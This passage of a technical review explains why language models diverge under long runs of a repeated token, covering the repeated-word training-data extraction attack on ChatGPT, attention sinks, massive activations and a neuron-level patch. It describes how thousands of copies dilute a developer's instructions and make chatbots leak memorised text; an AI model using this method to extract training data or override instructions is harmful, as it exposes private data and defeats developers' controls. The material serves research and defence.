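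The two teams ran different tests, however. Nasr and colleagues mostly asked the model to produce the repetition, while Breitenbach and Wood put thousands of copies into the prompt and searched for sequences that caused a failure. When they asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it repeated it correctly for more than 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out. That agrees with the stable curve Nasr and colleagues measured. The most likely explanation for both results is that repeated multi-token sequences are usually stable, but some cause a failure when a prompt contains enough copies.

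The other disagreement is about GPT-4. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the repeated-word attack worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, whereas Breitenbach and Wood report success with both. The methods again differed, as Breitenbach and Wood used two-token sequences and a version of GPT-4 that accepted very long prompts.

They also applied a looser standard for memorised text. They say that GPT-3.5's reply matched the program's documentation for over 100 tokens, but the matches they list are four separate stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, none of which would pass the 50-token test. GPT-4's Bible passage was very close to a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version but not identical, and the model did not produce it every time. Both replies almost certainly drew on memorised text, since a model is very unlikely to invent such close matches. Even so, these are only a handful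 of examples, from texts that appear all over the web. They are good evidence that GPT-4 could diverge, but do not show that it leaked memorised text at anything like the rate of GPT-3.5.

### Divergence without leaks

Divergence and leakage are separate events, and most models that diverge leak very little. The 2025 version of the paper defines a reply as divergent if the model first performs the repetitive task correctly and then writes something else. All 12 open models the group tested diverged by this definition, but they almost never went on to produce memorised text.

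Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved similarly, diverging in 44% of 3,750 runs. Of the tokens in those divergent replies, 0.35% were memorised, and these came from 23 documents.

Google has since repeated the test on newer models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes 3,750 prompts based on 125 different one-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and two smaller models from the previous generation about 69% of the time. The other prompts often failed because the models refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request. Memorised text made up about 0.2% of the divergent output, and much of it was standard code or common web text.

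| Model | Runs that diverged | Memorised text after divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 85.3% | fewer than 0.05% of cases |
| OPT 1.3B | 32.3% | almost none |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% of text |
| Gemini 2.5 family | about 59% | about 0.2% of text |

Pythia 1.4B and OPT 1.3B are small research models of about the same size, so size does not explain the difference between them. The figures in the last column are based on slightly different measures, but all are far below the roughly 3% for ChatGPT in 2023.

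The open models in this test were base models with no chat training, so divergence can't simply be a failure of safety training. A long run of one token disrupts a model's processing whether or not the model has learned to act as an assistant. In a chatbot, the disruption also ends the assistant's behaviour, and the model can then output what it learned in pretraining.

It is less clear why ChatGPT leaked so much more than the others. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it many times on the same documents. They found some support for this in other models, where more passes over the same data led to more extractable text. OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the question. *Retracing the Past* (2025) suggests that various models tend to produce memorised text when they suddenly become much less certain of the next token.

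According to the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI has patched this attack on ChatGPT, but the general problem of divergence remains. Google's figures support the second point, as the newer Gemini models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They do not show that the problem is growing, because the models differ in many other ways and a model that complies more often with requests to repeat a character has more chances to diverge. The divergence Google measured is also mostly a nuisance, because the model leaves the chat format without complying with dangerous requests.

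Models from 2026 still have trouble with repetitive text, but in a different way. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tested how well models copy a string of characters. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3.5 sometimes went on too long or stopped too early when copying 300 identical characters. Across strings of all lengths, it gave 112 empty replies, 69 of them for strings of one repeated character and none for random strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that leading models copied less accurately when a string contained more repeated passages.

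In these cases, the models made copying errors but did not switch to unrelated text. To copy a string, a model has to keep track of its place. The last few characters show where it is in a random string, but every place looks the same in a string of identical characters. This could explain why a model miscounts, but ChatGPT did not need to count when asked to repeat "poem" forever.

### The end-of-document conjecture

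Nasr and colleagues offered a possible explanation for divergence in the 2023 paper. In pretraining, developers usually join several documents into one training example, with an end-of-document token between them. Because each document is unrelated to the last, the model learns to ignore everything before this token.

OpenAI prevents users from putting the token into a prompt, where it might make ChatGPT disregard the conversation and begin a new document, such as a web page. Nasr and colleagues suspect that repeating one ordinary token many times has a similar effect.

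They tested the idea on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta that also diverges. In LLaMA, the beginning-of-sequence token plays the corresponding role. They gave the model one token repeated many times and took the query at each position in the last layer. They then compared it with the query of the beginning-of-sequence token, using cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (q · b) / (|q| × |b|)
```

Here *q* is the query of a repeated token, *b* is the query of the beginning-of-sequence token, and the vertical bars stand for a vector's length. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

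The similarity rose rapidly towards 1 as the token repeated, but not in ordinary text generated by the model. The model computes each query from a hidden state, so similar queries suggest similar hidden states, which lead to similar predictions. After enough copies, the model would then predict the next token much as it does at the start of a text.

The conjecture accounts for the sudden change of subject and the resemblance between divergent output and raw web text. It also applies to base models, which are trained on joined documents in the same way.

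The evidence for this conjecture is thin, though. The researchers observed that the queries became similar, but they did not test whether changing them stopped divergence. Different hidden states can also have similar queries, so similar queries may not lead to similar predictions. LLaMA 7B did not produce training data when it diverged, so the experiment does not help explain why ChatGPT leaked its training data. The conjecture also does not explain why one repeated token should resemble the start of a document when a repeated pair usually does not. Nasr and colleagues wrote that they could not explain that difference, and in the 2025 version of their paper they still called for research into why divergence occurs. That same year, Yona and colleagues traced divergence to the mechanism that turns the first token of a text into an attention sink.

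## From 2023: why models attend so heavily to the first token

Researchers discovered attention sinks in ordinary text while trying to limit how much memory chatbots use in long conversations, a problem unrelated to attacks. A chatbot stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid computing them again, so its memory use grows as the conversation continues. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits this growth, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the model's predictions become much worse once the first few tokens drop out of memory.

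They measured the damage with perplexity, which is calculated from the negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text). A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

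The damage varied between models. In a similar test, Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90 without the first tokens and 12.12 with them.

After the first two layers, Llama-2-7B gives most of its attention to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Other models have them too. In GPT2-Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024).

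The earlier "the cat sat" example shows why losing a sink is so harmful. Suppose a beginning-of-sequence token comes first, with a score of 5 and a value of (0, 0).

| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight with the extra token | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beginning of sequence | 5 | 148.413 | 0.930 | none |
| the | 2 | 7.389 | 0.046 | 0.665 |
| cat | 1 | 2.718 | 0.017 | 0.245 |
| sat | 0 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.090 |

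With the extra token, the output of the attention step is (0.053, 0.023). Without it, the output is (0.755, 0.335), about 14 times as large, so later layers receive numbers unlike those that occurred in training. In normal use, most of the weight goes to the sink, a token whose value is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state of "sat".

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the hidden states of sinks contain extremely large values, which they called massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical value in a hidden state has a magnitude of about 0.2, but the largest is 2,622. They defined a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

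In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at only two fixed places in the vector, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer and stay almost constant until the 30th of 32 layers. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

When Sun and colleagues set four of these massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model depends on them even though they carry almost no information about the text.

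In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) described a four-step process by which the first token attracts attention in LLaMA3-8B.

1. Before each attention step, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size. With invented numbers, (2000, 1, −1, 2) becomes roughly (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.002).
2. The massive activation now outweighs everything else, so the first token has almost the same key whatever word it is.
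3. This key points in a similar direction to the queries of later tokens. It therefore gets a high score, even though the key vector itself is short.
4. The value vector is short as well, so the first token contributes little despite its large weight.

### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues also trained small models, with about 60 million parameters, to see when sinks form. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run. Sinks did not emerge when the training dataset was much smaller.

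The sink can also form at a later token. When the researchers put the same token in second or third place in every training example, the sink moved to that position.

Chat training has little effect on sinks. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 99.02% to 98.85% in LLaMA3-8B, though it fell further in Mistral-7B, from 97.49% to 88.34%. Sinks therefore come from pretraining, as expected if they are involved in divergence, since base models also diverge.

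### A place for unused attention

Xiao and colleagues argue that attention sinks form because attention weights must sum to 1, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. The model can put the unused weight on a token with a negligible value vector, which barely changes the output. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that works this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector.

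Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing softmax in the attention formula with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their total, so that they summed to 1 again, the share rose to 30.24%. In a larger model with 1 billion parameters, switching to the sigmoid without this division cut the share from 45.11% to 2.46% but made the model's predictions slightly worse.

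In another test, they gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero, and the sink moved from the first token to this key. When they instead gave the key a large fixed value, which would have distorted the head's output, the sink moved back to the first token. Both results fit the view that a sink's purpose is to absorb attention weight without affecting the output.

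*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) adds theoretical support by proving that a softmax model needs a sink for certain tasks that depend on a trigger in the text.

### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Over many layers, the averaging in each attention step can make the hidden states of different tokens so similar that the model loses the distinctions between them. Sinks slow this by reducing how much information each token receives from the others.

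They support this with an upper limit on how strongly a small change to token *i* can affect the final hidden state of token *j*:

```
effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ × (sum, over all paths from i to j, of w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L)
```

Here *L* is the number of layers and *C* is a limit on how much any layer can magnify a change. A path is a route the change can take from token to token, one step per layer. Each *w* is the attention weight on one step of the path, added up over the heads, plus a fixed amount if the change stays at the same token. Suppose each layer has one head, which gives 80% of its attention to the sink. At most 20% is then left for any other token, so three steps between different non-sink tokens would multiply the product by at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

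To check this in Gemma 7B, the researchers changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. But removing it may also have damaged the model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with this token always in first place, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

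The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in those trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text, and found almost no sinks with examples of 128 tokens but many with longer ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, they found that the share of heads with at least 80% of their attention on the first token was 46.0% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73.5% with 70 billion and 78.3% with 405 billion.

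These trends fit the theory, but unused attention could also produce them. A longer text contains more that is irrelevant to any one head, and a larger model may have more specialised heads that are rarely needed. The two explanations are compatible, because a head that adds almost nothing to a hidden state also mixes almost nothing into it.

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) ran an experiment that helps to separate them. They trained the same eight-layer model in two ways on 96-token sequences, each ending with a question about something earlier in the sequence. The model gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token when it was trained to predict every token, but only 4.9% when it was trained to predict just the final answer.

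The need to make predictions at positions where little is relevant can explain the difference. The number of layers and the length of the text cannot, because they were the same in both versions. The model answered about equally well in both, so the sink did not help it find the answer. However, the model had only about a million parameters and answered only a third of the questions correctly, so the result may not hold for large models, where mixing could matter more.

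### A by-product of one layer

In May 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues proposed in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that sinks are a side effect of massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, they traced the activations to layer 7. A normalisation step there enlarges the first token's hidden state more than the others, and the feed-forward network then amplifies it greatly. Later layers carry the result forward almost unchanged. They conclude that sinks result from this process rather than from softmax.

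That October, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger down further in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They found that a single number in the input to one feed-forward network controls whether a token develops massive activations. The number's position in the input vector is fixed for each model. To trigger massive activations, it must be large enough in some models and small enough in others.

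These studies explain how a model builds a sink, but not why training produces a layer that builds one. Gu and colleagues' models with sigmoid attention had neither sinks nor massive activations, which suggests that the underlying cause is the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. Their models with an extra learned key had a sink on that key but no massive activations, so a model can have a sink without them. Massive activations seem to be a way of making an ordinary token serve as a sink.

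Shi and colleagues also showed that the first token's role is useful. They blocked part of the token's hidden state from entering attention in the later layers, starting with the numbers that normalisation amplifies most. Blocking 10% of the numbers raised the average score on five tests slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91, but blocking all of them lowered it to 37.89.

### Different models build sinks differently

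Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, analysed the sink in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This model adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. Each head adds a fixed vector, called a query bias, to all its queries. The key produced by the massive activations points in nearly the same direction as this bias, so the first token gets a high score from every later position.

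The researchers changed one part at a time and measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's own content | 56.1% |
| Replace the position vector for place 1 with that for place 2 | 1.7% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
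| Block the three main massive activations from the keys | 36.7% |
| Block three random numbers from the keys | 56.3% |

The sink in GPT-2 thus depends on position and hardly at all on which word is there. No single change to the query bias, the feed-forward networks or the keys removed it completely, so other parts must also contribute.

Other models form sinks without these parts. Many have no query bias, and some lack position vectors or even feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore argue that sinks meet some general need, which training satisfies with whatever parts are available, but they leave open what that need is. Because different models can form sinks with different parts, a fix aimed at one component may work in one model and fail in another.

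### Gated attention

If sinks exist because a head cannot output nothing, a design that allows it to do so should make them unnecessary. The extra score in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models is one such design. Another is gated attention, which Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested in more than 30 variants. In the most effective version, the model multiplies each head's output by a gate:

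```
gated output = output × sigmoid(x · W)
```

Here *x* is the current token's hidden state after normalisation and *W* is a learned matrix. The sigmoid keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. In the "cat" example without a sink, a gate of 0.05 would shrink the output from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.038, 0.017). The attention weights still sum to 1, but the gate can keep the head's output small without a sink.

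The table compares several variants in a model with 15 billion parameters. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

| Variant | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Same, but all heads share the gate | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
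| Same, but the gate ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Same, but the gate cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |
| Gate on the values only | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |

The gate that could not fall below 0.5 left the sink almost intact, which is strong evidence that sinks compensate for a head's inability to output nothing. The gate on the values reduced the largest activation by 88% but attention to the first token by only about a third. This is evidence against the view that sinks are just a by-product of massive activations.

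Gating also improved the model's predictions and its scores on most tests. Qiu and colleagues then took smaller models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and extended their limit to 128,000. At that length, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.65. The two had been almost equal at 32,000 tokens before the extension, so sinks may do little harm at the lengths a model has trained on.

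### Longer contexts and repeated tokens

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues published a plan to test whether gating still works at a million tokens, the advertised limit of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that combines gated attention with layers that use a fixed-size memory. They have not yet run that test, though the paper's title suggests they have. The paper's results come from models of about a million parameters on texts of 96 to 768 tokens.

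In these small models, gating lowered attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. That difference means little, because three training runs of the same ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The experiment therefore shows only that adding a gate is not enough if the model does not learn to close it.

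Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Rizwan and colleagues report a test with one token repeated many times. Gu and colleagues tried such prompts only on ordinary softmax models, so it is unclear whether a model with weaker sinks would also be less prone to repeated-token divergence. The answer may depend largely on how the model recognises the first token. GPT-2 has a learned vector for position 1, but models with rotary position encoding, such as LLaMA, have no such marker, and a run of one repeated token in these models can develop the same massive activations as the start of a text.

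## 2024 and 2025: how repeated tokens come to look like the start of a text

A very long run of one token draws attention weight away from the rest of the prompt, which weakens any instruction there. Because the copies are identical, a model may also process the latest copy almost as if it were the first token of a new text. Researchers proved both effects in 2024 and 2025, and found the neurons that create an attention sink when the second effect occurs.

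### How repeats dilute an instruction

Suppose a prompt contains an instruction of *k* tokens followed by *n* copies of some other token, and every attention score lies between −B and B. At a later position, the instruction gets the most weight if each of its tokens scores B and each copy scores −B. This gives an upper limit:

```
weight on instruction = (sum of exp(score) over the instruction)
                        / (the same sum + sum of exp(score) over the copies)
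                      ≤ k·exp(B) / (n·exp(−B))
                      = (k/n)·exp(2B)
```

The second line omits the instruction's own terms from the denominator, which can only make the fraction larger. Because *k* and B are fixed, doubling the number of copies halves the limit.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved this limit for a single token in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They also proved that a bound B exists in every layer of a standard transformer. Because the vocabulary is finite and each layer only averages vectors or applies continuous functions to them, the hidden states and scores stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. In one experiment, they trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size,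 but spread it more and more evenly as they kept doubling the number of items.

This invented example shows how quickly an instruction can fade. Suppose the instruction has 50 tokens, each scoring 3 higher than a copy of the repeated token. Since exp(3) is 20.09, each instruction token counts as much as 20.09 copies, so about 1,004 copies together count as much as the whole instruction.

| Copies | Weight on the instruction | Lead needed to keep half the weight |
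|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 7.6 |

An attention sink would reduce the weight on both the instruction and the copies, but would not change the ratio between them.

The last column shows how much higher each instruction token would have to score than a copy to keep half the weight. This lead has to grow by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of copies. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the text's length. According to the same paper, writing out a chain of thought solves the problem only if some token in that reasoning first gives substantial weight to the diluted text.

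A lead of 3 is realistic. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models a program file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. An instruction of 50 tokens with a lead of 5.82 would keep at least half the weight until there were about 17,000 copies.

However, individual heads in Gemma 7B had gaps as small as 0.09 and as large as 32.74. An instruction with a lead of 8 would still have 97% of the weight after 4,000 copies. This could explain why 4,000 copies of one control character did no harm in the Dropbox engineers' tests, while a few hundred copies of other text made GPT-3.5 ignore its instructions. OpenAI has not published the scores that would confirm this.

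The lead might also grow as the text gets longer. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed group of tokens competing with a growing group, but describes it as a special case in which the gap in scores does not grow with the number of competing tokens.

Dilution affects only what is in the prompt. A developer's instruction can lose attention weight, but a trained refusal has none because it is stored in the model's parameters. Repeats could also dilute the harmful request that should trigger the refusal, but the model would then have less information about what to answer.

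Any long text can dilute an instruction, so dilution alone does not explain the effect of repeated tokens. A 10,000-token passage from a novel would also take attention weight from the instruction, but that weight would be spread over many different value vectors. When a single token is repeated, all the weight taken from the instruction goes to copies of the same vector.

### Representational collapse

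In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues compared a long text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the final hidden states of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that the effect of position on attention scores fades with distance. They call this representational collapse, since the difference between the two inputs eventually becomes too small for the model to use.

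The problem is worse because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose one token has the value 0, all the tokens after it have the value 1, and all the scores are equal. With 50 ones the average is 50/51, or 0.98039, and with 51 it is 51/52, or 0.98077. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the values in this range are about 0.004 apart. Both averages would round to 0.98047, making 50 ones indistinguishable from 51.

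Barbero and colleagues observed the same effect in Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the 1s in a string and measured how much the last layer's hidden state changed when they added another 1. At about 50 digits, the change was close to the smallest difference the number format could represent. The change shrank more slowly when the digits varied. When they asked the model to copy a string of 1s, putting a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart.

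Collapse also seems to cause mistakes in larger models. The team gave Gemini 1.5 a string of ones with a single zero at the end and asked for the last digit. The model started answering "one" at only about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, because an early token can influence every later position and so has many more routes to the final position. It also did better when ones and zeros alternated.

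A weak point of the theorem is its assumption that the effect of position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always hold with rotary position encoding. But in simulations with random vectors, they found collapse with four different ways of handling position, and Gemma 7B itself uses rotary encoding.

Representational collapse explains why models miscount, but not why they diverge. If the hidden state hardly changes from one copy to the next, the prediction should hardly change either, so a model that has been repeating "poem" should keep repeating it. The model's actual behaviour depends on which hidden state it approaches as the word repeats.

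### Why a long run approaches a single token

In 2025, Yona and colleagues analysed prompts made of a fixed number of opening tokens followed by *n* copies of one token. They proved that as *n* grows, the difference between the hidden state of the last copy and that of the same token with nothing before it shrinks to zero.

The reason is that an average of identical vectors is that same vector. Let *w* be the total weight on the opening tokens, *u* the weighted average of their values, and *v* the value of the repeated token. The attention output at the last copy is:

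```
output = w·u + (1 − w)·v
```

Dilution shrinks *w* towards zero, so the output approaches *v*. When a token stands alone, its weight on itself must be 1, so its output is exactly *v*.

For example, suppose *u* is (0, 1), *v* is (1, 0), and *w* has the values from the earlier table. The output is (0.499, 0.501) after 1,000 copies, (0.909, 0.091) after 10,000 and (0.990, 0.010) after 100,000. The output for the token alone is (1, 0).

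The same argument works in later layers, with one complication. After the first layer, the early copies still carry traces of the opening tokens, so their values are not all identical. But only a fixed number of copies differ from the lone token by more than any chosen amount, and the rest of the run dilutes those as well. (The published proof compares only the last position at this step, which is not quite enough because attention also draws on earlier positions. Applying the dilution limit again closes the gap.)

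Rotary encoding does not prevent this convergence, because it can change how the model divides weight among the copies but does not make their values different. The theorem covers any bounded encoding that acts only on queries and keys, but not GPT-2's position vectors or designs that also rotate the values. Gu and colleagues found that GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, still gave the first token a lot of attention in a text of identical tokens. They proved that a model with rotary encoding cannot do this when the text is long enough, because its weight spreads over all the copies.

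Barbero and colleagues recommend limiting certain layers to a window of recent tokens, as some models already do, to remedy representational collapse. The window caps the number of competing tokens. It would not help if the repeated run were longer than the window, because every value inside would then be the same and the first layer's output would equal *v* exactly.

The theorem describes what happens as the run grows without limit, so it does not give the number of copies needed in practice. To see how quickly the convergence happens, Yona and colleagues put a beginning-of-sequence token, a short opening and up to 500 copies of a word into LLaMA-2. They compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the word alone. The difference clearly shrank for all four words, at lengths well within what the model accepts.

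The theorem also helps explain why Nasr and colleagues saw a repeated token's queries become similar to those of a beginning-of-sequence token. The last copy comes to resemble a token in the first position, and models such as LLaMA-2 turn whatever token is there into an attention sink.

### From a repeated token to an attention sink

Yona and colleagues then traced how LLaMA-2-7B detects the first token and what happens when a long run of repeated tokens looks like it. The process has four steps.

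1. The first attention layer marks any token that can attend only to itself. In this layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so the heads prefer other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, and its output is its own value. This puts it in a different region of the hidden-state space from later tokens, and the researchers found a single neuron that separates the two groups perfectly.
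2. Sink neurons in the next layer's feed-forward network respond to this mark. They add a very large vector to the token's hidden state, which makes it an attention sink in later layers.
3. In a long run, the heads find almost nothing but copies of the same token. The attention output is again close to that token's own value, so the later copies get the same mark and activate the same sink neurons.
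4. Later layers then give the copies about as much attention as they normally give the first token. This disrupts the model's processing, and it diverges.

LLaMA-2 identifies the first token through a side effect of the causal mask, which leaves that token with no other tokens to mix with. It does not use the token's position directly.

These steps may also explain why divergence is so sudden. The dilution limit falls smoothly, but Nasr and colleagues saw the probability of another copy drop sharply after about 250 copies. A neuron that responds strongly once a hidden state enters a certain region could make a gradual change abrupt. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for the drop in the OpenAI model they measured.

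To find the sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they added to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token. They then set the top-ranked ones to zero, a form of ablation. In LLaMA-2, this greatly reduced the length of the hidden state for both the beginning-of-sequence token and tokens repeated 1,200 times. They had chosen the neurons without using repeated tokens, so the result is good evidence that the same neurons act in both cases.

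They found sink neurons in four models and recorded how many copies it took to create a sink.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer with the sink neurons | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | third | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | second | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | second | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | second | 2 |

The number rose with each generation of Meta's models, but three models are too few to show a trend, and they differ in many other ways. Even 4,000 copies of a short word are easy to produce. Two of the four models were further trained to follow instructions, which evidently did not remove the sink neurons.

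### A patch for the sink neuron

Because so few neurons are responsible, Yona and colleagues could try to fix the problem without retraining the model. Their patch for LLaMA-2 changes one neuron in the second layer. While the model processes a prompt, the patch records the neuron's value at the second token, which is not normally an attention sink. It then sets the neuron to this value at every later position, including those of newly generated tokens. The first token keeps its own value, so the model still has its normal attention sink.

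The researchers applied such patches to three models and gave them five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
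| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for LLaMA-2, whose average score rose by 0.22 points. But Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by an average of 0.68 points, so the patch may have made Mistral slightly worse.

The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker, because it consists of a few sample outputs rather than a measured rate. The ablations show only that sink neurons enlarge the hidden states of repeated tokens, so the patch is the main evidence that this enlargement causes the model to diverge.

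The patch also leaves the convergence in place. A patched model still cannot easily distinguish a long run of a token from a single one, and the run still dilutes the instruction. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully removed the vulnerability. But the patch has an advantage over the filters OpenAI introduced, because it acts on the neuron rather than the prompt. Inputs without repeated tokens can activate the same sink neurons, so a filter on repeats does not remove the cause.

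### Evidence from other models

Two groups have since tested parts of this explanation by different methods. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sinks in LLaMA-2-7B without using repeated tokens. They searched for neurons with unusually large weights and found neuron 7890 in the second layer, one of the two sink neurons that Yona and colleagues had already identified.

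They explain the mark in terms of variance, meaning how much the attention output at one position varies between random texts. Averaging many different values cancels out much of this variation. If the values are independent and equally weighted, an average of 100 has a hundredth of the variance of one. The first token's output is not an average, so it keeps its full variance and stands out. Averaging identical values does not reduce the variance, and Li and colleagues argue that this is why repeated tokens look like the first one.

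They also tested this directly by blocking one token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became a new sink in both LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Exaggerating how far a token's attention output differed from the average also created a sink. Making the output vector longer did not, so the neurons must respond to more than its length.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, ran a similar test on five models. They forced the 16th token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself, and counted the heads that gave it more than 30% of their attention on average. In a separate test, they used 64-token texts in which every token except the second was the same.

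| Model | Heads with a sink at the 16th token, normally | Same, when it attends only to itself | Heads with a sink at the first token of a repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% |

The middle columns show that a token with nothing to mix with tends to become a sink in all five models, though the effect is much weaker in Mistral.

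The repetitive texts test the idea that mixing identical values has the same effect as not mixing. When all 64 tokens were the same, every token developed massive activations in Llama-3.2-3B. None of the five models had a sink at the first token, because no token stood out. When the second token was different, the first token became a sink in most models, but the copies after the second token no longer had massive activations, because the one different token changed the average of the values mixed into them.

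Dilution can explain why this result differs from the one in LLaMA-2, where 1,000 copies produced a sink after an ordinary opening. Sixty-two copies may be too few to outweigh one different token, while 1,000 are enough. Kiya and colleagues tested texts of up to 256 tokens, well short of the numbers in the earlier table.

### Where the explanation fits poorly

Some tokens in LLaMA-2 did not form sinks when Yona and colleagues repeated them. The theorem implies that any token that forms a sink in the first position should eventually form one when repeated, so these tokens may need more repetitions. Such differences could be one reason why some words were much more effective than others against ChatGPT. But the theorem does not predict which tokens will need more repetitions, so the exceptions neither confirm nor refute it.

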